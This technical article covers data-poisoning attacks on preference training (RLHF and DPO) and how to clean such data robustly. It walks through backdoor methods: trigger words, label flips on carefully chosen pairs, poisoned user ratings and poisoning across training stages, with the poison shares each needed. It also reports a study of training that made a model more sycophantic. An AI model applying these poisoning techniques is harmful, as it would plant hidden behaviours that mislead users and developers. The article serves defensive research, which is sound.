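# Attacks on the cleaning of preference data, and how to clean it robustly

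## How preference data trains a model and where it is cleaned

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which answers people prefer. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. Before this training, a model learns language from large amounts of text (pre-training) and learns to respond as an assistant from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training is the first stage that compares answers with each other, and developers rely on it for much of a model's helpfulness and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

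Any large dataset contains some bad pairs. Annotators make mistakes, the models that now do much of the labelling have biases, and public datasets include contributions from people the developer does not know. A few of these people may be attackers who add or alter pairs to change what the trained model does, which is called poisoning. Developers clean their data partly to guard against poisoning. Cleaning can fail by keeping a bad pair or deleting a good one, and an attacker can try to cause either error.

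### One pair, from prompt to model

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese group LLM-jp, describes how a current pipeline builds a preference pair. The team first takes a prompt, usually from the data it has already used for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answers the prompt four times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A larger judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then scores each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. If the scores are 9, 7, 7 and 4, the answer with 9 becomes the chosen answer, the one with 4 becomes the rejected answer, and the team discards the other two.

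The team then keeps the pair only if the best score is above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst, as it is here. It discards any pair in which one answer is more than one and a half times as long as the other, since a model that sees many such pairs may learn to prefer a certain length. Safety prompts go through a separate judging step, with a scale from 1 to 5 and looser thresholds. For the smaller of its two models, the team made two training passes over the remaining 154,561 pairs, of which 1,193, less than 1%, came from the source of safety prompts.

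No person compared the answers in this pipeline, but older datasets relied on human judgments. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes how crowdworkers made Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset that appears in much of the research on cleaning. They talked to a model and picked one of two answers, choosing the more helpful one in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. So "better" can mean different things within a single dataset, which makes the dataset harder to clean.

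### What training does with the pair

There are two common ways to train on the pair. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with a reward model: a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, a score r for an answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Training then minimises this loss for each pair:

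loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. The model already gives the chosen answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, so training on this pair widens the gap only a little.

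Flipping the label on the same pair changes the difference to −1, so σ falls to about 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient on the score gap has size 1 − σ, so it grows from 0.27 to 0.73, and it now pushes the gap in the wrong direction. Other things being equal, a wrong label produces a larger gradient the more confident the model was in the right answer. With a gap of 3, the gradient is about 0.05 for the correct label and about 0.95 for the flipped one, roughly twenty times as large.

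Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning moves the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model) and asks how much more probable each answer has become since training began. It subtracts the figure for the rejected answer from the figure for the chosen one, and puts the result into the same function as before:

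loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At the first step the two models are identical, the bracket is zero, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If the log-probability of the chosen answer later rises by 4 and that of the rejected answer falls by 6, the bracket is 10. With β at 0.1 the loss is again about 0.31.

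The two losses have the same form, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that a DPO update also gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. In RLHF, a pair changes a reward model, which the developer can test before using it to train the language model, whereas in DPO it changes the language model directly. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF.

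### Five kinds of filter

Yeh and Li separate the decision about which pairs are unreliable from the decision to delete them or flip their labels. In their tests of 13 cleaning methods, deleting pairs generally gave better models than flipping labels. Flipping only helps if the annotator picked the wrong answer, and many unreliable pairs have other faults, such as a vague prompt or two harmful answers.

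The simplest filters remove duplicates and broken records, and how much they remove depends on the dataset. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports 11 duplicates and 101 records with an empty field among 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) started with 3,000 pairs of reasoning problems and kept 1,659 after removing repeated questions and pairs whose two answers reached the same result.

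Rules, such as LLM-jp's length limit, and classifiers come next. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented models, filters by topic and removes answers in which the model claims to come from another company. It applies these filters only to the chosen answers, because a bad rejected answer may provide a useful contrast.

A language-model judge can also check existing labels. It scores both answers, and the developer treats the pair as suspect if the rejected answer scores higher. A reward model can be used in the same way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) drops every pair whose chosen answer has the lower reward. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) extends this kind of filtering to tens of millions of pairs, with no human annotation at that stage.

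The details of such a filter can decide whether it helps or harms the model. Yeh and Li had six reward models vote on the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers to harmful prompts. When they deleted each pair whose label a majority of the six rejected, the average score of the resulting model's answers rose from 6.3 to 8.5. When they deleted only the pairs whose label all six rejected, the score fell from 6.3 to 3.3. This is surprising, because the second rule deletes a subset of what the first deletes, so one would expect a smaller benefit. The success of one cleaning rule is therefore not a good basis for judging a similar one.

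Outlier detection converts each pair into a list of numbers, usually from inside a model, and flags pairs that lie far from the rest or from a trusted sample. It depends on bad pairs being unusual, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their poisoned pairs got past such detectors.

An attribution filter estimates how much each pair contributed to some behaviour of the trained model. The developer supplies a small reference set of trusted examples, and the filter estimates whether each pair helps or harms the model's performance on it. It often does this with an influence function, a formula for the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight. The filter needs a model already trained on the data, so the developer has to train, score the pairs, clean the data, and train again. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues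 (2025) flipped about 6.6% of the labels in a 15,000-pair sample of HH-RLHF so that they favoured long answers. Their attribution filter ranked a flipped pair as more suspect than an untouched one about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for outlier methods and 50% for guessing.

Deduplication, rules and classifiers, and judges all filter a pair by its content. Outlier detection mostly does too, though it uses a model's internal representation of the text, and some versions use training gradients. Only attribution filters try to measure a pair's effect on the model.

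Preference data can teach a model a fault even when a search of the data finds no examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3 7B drops a correct answer when the user objects to it. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. They searched the preference data and found only 11 pairs in which a user corrects a fact, and the model never wrongly gives in. The fault came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as prone to this fault as the small one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on it with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

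A judge reading these pairs one by one would have found nothing to object to. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs based on attribution scores, but this also helped little because the effect was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

### Bad pairs kept, good pairs thrown away

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives an example of a bad pair from HH-RLHF. The user asks for the home address of a US senator. One answer is a refusal. The other, which begins "Sure, what's your question?", is labeled as better. If cleaning leaves this pair in the dataset, training on it teaches the model to comply with such requests.

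Pairs that put an unsafe answer above a safe one are rare, making up about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF and just under 2% of HH-RLHF. These figures are derived from percentages published by Kumar and colleagues, who had a judge model classify every answer in both datasets as safe or unsafe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which were 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs. In HH-RLHF, most pairs have two safe answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, most pairs have two unsafe answers, and the label marks the less harmful one, as the dataset's makers intended. Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted" because 82.2% of the chosen answers are unsafe, but only 2.1% of the rejected answers are safe.

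Even a few bad preference pairs can make a model less safe. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) used a safety classifier to find and delete the few pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF whose rejected answer was clearly safer than the chosen one. A model trained on the remaining pairs was significantly safer than one trained on the full set.

The opposite failure is wrongful removal, the deletion of a correct and useful pair. For example, a man asks for messages that will frighten his former partner into coming back. One answer contains the messages, the other is a refusal that suggests someone he could talk to, and the label marks the refusal as better. Most of the text in this pair is abusive, so a classifier that runs over the whole record will probably flag it. But training on the pair makes the model less likely to write the threats and more likely to refuse.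 A developer who deletes the pair loses a useful example of safe behaviour. Flipping the label is worse, because it trains the model to write the threats.

Developers build such pairs on purpose. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using a system prompt to make the model refuse, then taking that refusal as the chosen answer. Filtering only the chosen answers, as the Olmo 3 developers did, avoids part of the problem, but refusals can also trigger a filter. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) reports that a content filter blocked an answer for calling a claim a harmful stereotype. That filter checked a deployed model's output, but the same classifier could be used to clean training data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, notes that Meta removed overly apologetic answers when it prepared data for Llama 3, and that it is unclear whether this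 covered preference data. A crude rule for removing apologetic answers would also remove any refusal that opens with "I'm sorry". Pairs can also be lost by accident when a judge fails to return a score, and *SP^2DPO* lists model providers' content filters among the reasons this might happen.

LLM-jp has so few safety pairs that a filter that deleted 1% of its data could, in the worst case, delete every safety pair, and an average helpfulness score might hardly change. *SAFER* (2025), which cleans data using the internal features of a reward model, got its best safety scores after removing 4% of the pairs. Safety declined when more were removed, which the researchers attributed to the loss of rare but informative borderline cases.

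Yeh and Li concede that their benchmark cannot count how many correct pairs a cleaning method removes, because nobody knows the true label of every pair. They can only measure the model trained on the cleaned data. Min and colleagues had annotators check the 100 pairs in the original HH-RLHF data that their attribution filter flagged most strongly. The annotators judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random 100 pairs, only 13 were mislabelled. The filter was therefore far better than chance at finding bad labels, but deleting all 100 flagged pairs would have removed 38 correct pairs along with the 47 mislabelled ones.

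## Deciding what an attacker could change, and how little would be enough

How thoroughly a developer needs to clean a dataset depends on who could have tampered with it. A threat model is a written document that lists every route by which other people's data enters the dataset and, for each route, what an attacker could change, how many pairs they could reach, what they would know and what they might want. The developer can then test a filter against attacks that could happen to that dataset and set aside those that would need access nobody has.

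### Where an attacker can get in

Most suppliers control only some parts of a preference pair.

| Supplier | Prompt | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | usually fixed | fixed | chooses |
| User who rates a deployed model | writes | can only influence through the prompt | chooses |
| Contributor to a public dataset | writes | writes | chooses |
| Model that writes answers | fixed | writes | fixed |
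| Model that judges answers | fixed | fixed | chooses |

Paid annotators normally receive a prompt and two answers that are already written, so a dishonest one can only flip labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call label flipping arguably the most realistic attack. Some annotators, such as the crowdworkers who made HH-RLHF, also write the user's side of each conversation, so a dishonest one could choose the prompts too.

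Users choose the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that control over the prompt and rating can be enough to plant false claims. Their simulated attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a positive rating whenever it picks the false one. If the provider later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to prefer the false claim when other users ask. They tested this in the laboratory on open models with about 7 billion parameters, and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. User feedback can also cause problems without an attacker. As an example, they cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user, in GPT-4o.

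Anyone who contributes to a public dataset can write whole pairs. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often use the same pairs for supervised fine-tuning and to train the reward model, so a single poisoned dataset may affect both stages.

Other models now write many of the answers and labels. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, note that developers who rely on annotators or on another company's model usually lack a full history of their data. An attacker who compromised a judge model could mislabel any pair it scored. The models that write answers and labels belong in the threat model even if nobody has tampered with them. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, the choice of answer-writing models alone made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

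### What the attacker knows

A user may know nothing about the training data, and an annotator may have seen only the pairs they labelled. A contributor to a public dataset can download all of it, but may not know which model the developer will train or what other data the developer will use.

Many published attacks assume more than this. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a clean copy of the target model and used it to choose which pairs to poison. When they compared the choices for three models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top choices, but Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. An attacker who prepares for the wrong model therefore probably loses much of the benefit of choosing carefully, although the comparison measured the overlap between lists and not the damage that a list made for one model would do to another.

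Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs. Fifty paid annotators labelled 60,000 of them, 1,200 each, while 30,000 came from a public dataset and 10,000 came from users. One annotator could flip up to 1,200 labels, or 1.2% of the dataset, and would know only those pairs. Five annotators working together could flip up to 6,000. Someone who wrote 2% of the public dataset would control 600 whole pairs, including the prompts, and could read the other 29,400 first. A user with several accounts might supply a few hundred ratings on prompts of their choice. The threat model should give these numbers, because the developer next needs to know whether 600 pairs or 1,200 labels could do any harm.

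### How much poison the experiments used

In one of the first attacks, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They added a secret word to the end of some prompts and flipped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. The trained model then complied with harmful requests on many topics whenever the word was present. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, this required poisoning 3 to 4% of the data when the developer used RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

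Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that annotators usually cannot edit prompts, and that a strange word repeated across a dataset is easy to find. Their attack, RankPoison, only flips labels. It aims to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because many providers charge by length. It looks for pairs whose rejected answer is much longer than the chosen one, and avoids pairs whose answers get very different quality scores from a clean reward model.

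They flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF. Its answers were longer than the clean model's for 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when they flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs whose longer answer had lost. The selected flips also increased the share of harmful answers less, from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for the random flips. A developer who monitored only safety would therefore have been less likely to notice the more effective attack.

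An annotator can plant a backdoor without editing any prompts by choosing a trigger word that is already common in them. When Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions containing "How", the model gave longer answers to 70.2% of prompts that began with that word and 54.4% of those that did not.

Baumgärtner and colleagues gave the attacker more power by letting them add whole pairs. Adding pairs equal to 1 to 5% of the original data made the model mention a chosen entity, positively or negatively as the attacker wished.

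The smallest share was 0.5%, which Pathmanathan and colleagues reported was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. That was about 212 of the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They chose the pairs on which the clean copy of the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, then added a trigger to each prompt and flipped each pair's label. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned model's answers were, from 1 to 5. After five training passes, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of pairs chosen this way and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random.

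The attack's effect depends heavily on the number of passes. After two passes, the number LLM-jp used for its smaller model, the same 0.5% scored only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs. At 0.1%, careful selection made no clear difference even after five passes. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip a carefully chosen 25% of the labels to get the effect of flipping 50% at random. A backdoor needs fewer flipped labels because the clean data gives no guidance on the inputs it concerns, whereas a general shift towards harmful answers has to overcome all the correct pairs.

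### Comparing 22 models

The experiments above are hard to compare because they used different models and goals. Fu and colleagues ran the same attacks on 22 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO, in eight scenarios. In four of them, the poison made up 3% of HH-RLHF and trained the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt ended with a certain ordinary question. In the other four, the poison was 5% of UltraFeedback and made the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the same question appeared. The attacker could edit prompts and labels, and could use a commercial language model to rewrite answers.

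With the same 3% of poison, the trigger's average effect on the rate of mentions ranged from an increase of 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most of the models stayed within 2 points of a clean one, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it was 2.3 points at 6 billion and 0.7 at 9 billion. The effects of the attacks on quality varied less between models, but depended on which quality they targeted. Helpfulness dropped by 21 to 58 points on the scale of the reward model used for scoring, and honesty by less than 12.

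Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share r between 0.01% and 5% and measured f, how often the model mentioned the entity. They fitted a log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of f rises in a straight line with r. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fit was:

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

With natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the rate of mentions by about four. Six such fits, for three models and two entities, explained between 71% and 99% of the variation.

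They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The fitted curve gives only weak support for this, since a curve of this kind is flattest at the low end. In the example above, 0.1% poison raises a rate of about 0.06% by roughly a seventh. The curve also can't hold for every share of poison, because no rate can exceed 100%. For Llama-3-8B and Trump, it passes that limit at about 2.7% poison. The curve describes these experiments, and a developer should not use it to work out a safe share of poison.

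The choice of trigger can matter as much as the amount of poison. An ordinary question used as the trigger raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while a phrase unrelated to the conversation raised them by 93.6. The unrelated phrase is easier to find in the data, however, so an attacker has to choose between a stronger effect and better concealment. Even a defender who finds the trigger may not know every prompt that sets off the attack. In another test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and the clean ones as 2022 or 2023. The poisoned models also gave less helpful answers when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which appeared nowhere in the training data.

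### Does the share matter, or the count?

Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean ratings separately and found that a larger dataset did not force the attacker to poison more ratings. Most of these studies express poison as a percentage, which suggests that it would. Their model chose a false financial headline in 34% of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and in 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most clean ratings concern other subjects and don't cancel that push. If so, collecting more clean data gives little protection.

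The evidence for this comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. On open questions about the false news or an invented animal, the model went back to its original answers at poison levels that had worked in multiple choice. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model had already learned both the safe and the unsafe version. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, it used a known unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended coding answers.

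The main experiments also used KTO, a training method that learns from single positive or negative ratings instead of pairs. With DPO, which learns from pairs, the model chose the false claim about the invented animal in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but models trained with KTO chose the false claim in 51 to 65% of multiple-choice questions. Attacks through user ratings therefore look less effective against a developer who uses DPO than the main results suggest.

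### Why label flips add up

Mathematical work from 2025 and 2026 helps explain how a small set of flips can change a model. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a simplified form of DPO with a log-linear model. The model represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and training changes only their weights. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. In a real language model, the features also change during training, so the results apply only approximately.

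Take one pair, and let Δψ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Let m be the gap that goes into the function σ in the DPO loss. The gradients are:

correct label: −β(1 − σ(m))Δψ

flipped label: +βσ(m)Δψ

Subtracting the first from the second leaves βΔψ, which does not depend on m. The same is true of the earlier reward-model example, where the gradients for the correct and the flipped label (0.27 and 0.73, or 0.05 and 0.95) add up to 1 whatever the score gap. A flip shifts the gradient by the same amount in the same direction throughout training, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the shift before training starts.

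To make training end at a particular target model, the attacker needs flips whose combined shifts cancel the pull of the clean data at that target. If every answer's feature list has length at most 1, each shift has length at most 2β, so the number of flips must be at least the length of the pull divided by 2β. With β at 0.1 and a pull of length 20, that is at least 100 flips. The attack may take many more, or be impossible, if the available shifts point in the wrong directions.

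This also helps explain the advantage of the careful selection by Pathmanathan and colleagues. In the log-linear model, a pair has a large gap m when its feature difference points in the direction that clean training moved the weights. Flipping that pair pushes the weights in the opposite direction. The advantage comes from the direction of the shift, because its size does not depend on how confident the model is.

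The theory helps a defender by giving conditions under which no choice of K flips can reach a given target. One such condition holds when the pull of the clean data is strong compared with the individual shifts and those shifts point in different directions. However, the developer has to name the target first, and failing the test does not prove that an attack exists. Yang and colleagues ran small experiments, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401, and built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution was certain to exist. The experiments confirm that an algorithm can find such a set, but they do not address how many flips it would take to make a real language model dangerous.

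### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka and colleagues study how few labels a malicious annotator needs to flip to produce a given reward model. They begin with a reward model that has n fixed features and is trained on N preference pairs. The labels affect this model only through n weighted sums. When N is much larger than n, many patterns of labels give the same sums and therefore the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the pattern that requires the fewest flips.

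Finding this pattern is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. The assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the features and can set the probability of each label to any value between 0 and 1. Another assumption is that the developer's training reaches the exact optimum. In practice the attacker has to round the probabilities to whole labels, which weakens the effect.

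To see how much this helps against real models, the researchers started with RankPoison's 5% of flips and looked for a smaller set, then trained three language models with DPO. They needed 8 to 13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF, which had 73,907 pairs, and 20 to 30% fewer on HH-RLHF, which had 160,800. The largest reduction was from 5% to about 3.5%. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. For the smallest model on HH-RLHF, the increase in answer length fell by half. On a dataset of 3,820 pairs, they could not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training pairs.

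When a model has more features, an attacker thus has less room to reduce the number of poisoned pairs, at least while the features stay fixed. The developer can use the same mathematics to estimate which reward models an untrusted annotator could produce by labelling k pairs. In practice, though, the reduction is modest, and a threat model built on RankPoison's 5% would not change much.

### Adding enough pairs to reach a target

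An attacker who can write new pairs has more freedom than one who flips existing labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many pairs an attacker would need to add to make RLHF or DPO produce a chosen target model. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the training setup and can write a pair with any difference in features. As in the work on label flips, the features stay fixed.

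Yang and colleagues give upper bounds on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs, meaning numbers that are certain to be enough. These bounds grow in proportion to the clean dataset. A smaller number might also work, so the bounds don't support their conclusion that the attacker needs to add a large number of pairs. For RLHF with single answers, one of the bounds is roughly 7.2 times the size of the clean dataset if the target reward model has weights of length 1. With 100,000 clean pairs, that comes to about 720,000 poisoned pairs, far above the few hundred that have changed models in experiments.

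A lower bound would be more informative for the developer. Nika and colleagues prove one for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it is negative for a large dataset and rules nothing out. Neither result settles whether the share or the count matters, or shows that a larger dataset is safer.

They also compare the two training methods. The further the target is from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with RLHF. This seems to conflict with the experimental finding that DPO is easier to poison. The difference may be partly because the experiments used backdoors, which leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged.

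### Poison in more than one training stage

Testing the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data separately can mislead a developer, even when each dataset seems safe. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned randomly chosen examples in both datasets with the same trigger phrase, then measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained the phrase.

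For Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning had no effect after clean DPO. Poisoning the DPO pairs alone, at 1.5%, gave the attack a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave 100%.

Sanderson and colleagues treat the combined attack and the DPO-only attack as poisoning equal amounts of data, but the fine-tuning percentage counts only the 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. If they used the whole harmlessness part of HH-RLHF for DPO, the combined attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack about 640. The way the poisoned examples were split between the two stages still mattered. When 2% of the refusals and only 0.5% of the DPO pairs were poisoned, the success rate was 60.8%.

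RLHF with PPO was harder to attack. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the same was true of poisoning the refusals. Doing both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. A round of DPO on clean data between the two stages largely suppressed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested two independent attackers with different triggers. Each trigger had its own effect, the later stage dominated, and the two attacks did not clearly strengthen each other. The most serious case is therefore one attacker, or several who agree on a trigger, with access to both stages. A public dataset that a developer uses for both stages would give an attacker that access.

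### From percentages to counts

The table below scales each result to a dataset of 100,000 pairs, assuming that an attack's success depends on the share of the data changed. If it depends on the count instead, the original numbers apply, and the attacker would need 212 pairs where the table gives 500, or 100 ratings where it gives 1,000. None of these figures is a proven minimum. They describe attacks on unfiltered data, and an attacker who must get past a filter may need more pairs or different ones.

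For the developer with 100,000 pairs, the public dataset looks like the most urgent concern. A contributor with 600 whole pairs has more than the 500 in the first row, although that attack also depends on knowing the model and on several training passes. A single annotator's 1,200 flips are well below the 5,000 in RankPoison, but that does not prove them harmless. Five annotators together could exceed 5,000.

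| Study and goal | What the attacker changes | Share | Out of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: harmful backdoor, DPO, carefully chosen pairs | prompts and labels | 0.5% | 500 |
| Hillel and colleagues: false news in multiple choice, KTO | prompts and ratings | about 1% | 1,000 |
| Sanderson and colleagues: harmful backdoor, DPO after poisoned fine-tuning | prompts and labels | 1% | 1,000, plus fine-tuning examples |
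| Sanderson and colleagues: harmful backdoor, DPO only | prompts and labels | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues: mentions of an entity, RLHF | adds whole pairs | 1–5% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Fu and colleagues: mentions of an entity, DPO | prompts and chosen answers | 3% | 3,000 |
| Rando and Tramèr: harmful backdoor, RLHF | prompts and labels | 3–4% | 3,000–4,000 |
| Kusaka and colleagues: longer answers, DPO | labels | 3.5–4.6% | 3,500–4,600 |
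| Pathmanathan and colleagues: harmful backdoor, DPO, random pairs | prompts and labels | 4–5% | 4,000–5,000 |
| Wang and colleagues: longer answers, RLHF | labels | 5% | 5,000 |
| Fu and colleagues: lower quality, DPO | prompts and labels | 5% | 5,000 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues: harmful answers without a trigger, DPO | labels | 25% | 25,000 |

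## Scoring preference pairs by their effect on the model

A poisoned pair may read like any other, but it has to change the model somehow, or an attacker would gain nothing by adding it. An attribution filter tries to measure that change. The developer with 100,000 pairs would use one as follows:

1. Choose a reference set, anywhere from fifty to a few thousand trusted pairs that show how the model should behave.
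2. Train a model on all 100,000 pairs.
3. Give each pair a score that estimates how much it raised or lowered the trained model's loss on the reference set.
4. Set a threshold, such as the worst 5% of scores.
5. Delete the pairs beyond the threshold, or flip their labels.
6. Train again from the same starting model and measure the result on examples that played no part in the scoring.

The last step needs a control model trained after deleting the same number of pairs at random, because deleting any tenth of the data shortens training and can weaken a behaviour.

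### The influence formula

The exact way to score a pair would be to delete it, train again and compare the two models. For 100,000 pairs that means 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. In the form that Min and colleagues use, the score of pair i is:

score = −∇L_ref^T H^−1 ∇ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on pair i, and L_ref is its loss on the reference set. The gradient ∇ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

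The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At the end of training, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Giving pair i a little extra weight ε adds ε∇ℓ_i to that gradient, so the parameters must move to bring it back to zero. To a first approximation they move by −εH^−1∇ℓ_i, which is further in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying this movement by ∇L_ref gives the approximate change in the reference loss.

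A positive score therefore means that more weight on the pair would raise the reference loss, so the pair is harmful as measured by the reference set, while a negative score means it helps. Deleting one pair out of N is like setting ε to −1/N, so it changes the reference loss by about −score/N. Some researchers drop the minus sign, so that high scores mark the helpful pairs, as in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

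The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the change in weight is small. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and a filter may delete thousands of pairs at once, so the scores are estimates even when the arithmetic is exact.

### A worked example

The formula becomes simpler for a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and let m be the model's margin on the pair, meaning the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The loss is −log σ(m) and its gradient is −σ(−m)d. With a single reference pair, the influence score becomes:

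score = −σ(−m_ref) σ(−m_i) d_ref^T H^−1 d_i

Both σ factors are positive, so the sign depends only on the last factor. A training pair helps if, after H^−1 rescales the directions, its feature difference points in broadly the same direction as the reference pair's.

Suppose the model has two features, accuracy and length, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so it wrongly gives some credit for length. The chosen answer in the reference pair is more accurate by 1 and shorter by 1, so d_ref is (1, −1), the margin is 0.5 and σ(−0.5) is 0.38. Let H be a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.1, so that H^−1 multiplies accuracy by 5 and length by 10.

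| | Pair A: chosen answer more accurate, same length | Pair B: chosen answer less accurate, longer |
|---|---|---|
| d | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| m | 1 | 0 |
| σ(−m) | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| d_ref^T H^−1 d | 5 | −25 |
| Score | −0.5 | +4.7 |

The filter would keep pair A and flag pair B. But in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, deleting B lowers the reference loss by only about 0.0005, so any benefit from such a filter would have to come from deleting many pairs whose small effects add up.

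Flipping the label on B has twice the effect of deleting it, because it replaces a score of +4.7 with one of −4.7. In general, deletion has only a fraction σ(−m_i) of the effect of flipping. Flipping also does correspondingly more damage than deletion when the original label was right. Because σ(−m_i) is small when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, such a pair scores close to zero, whatever the model would learn from it.

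Zhang and colleagues derive a score of the same form for DPO. The margin m becomes the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and d becomes β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Their score omits H.

### Cheaper scores

Min and colleagues trained their reward model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. These still numbered 42 million, so their Hessian, H, would have more than a million billion entries. They used DataInf, an existing approximation that replaces the inverse of H with a calculation based on dot products between gradients.

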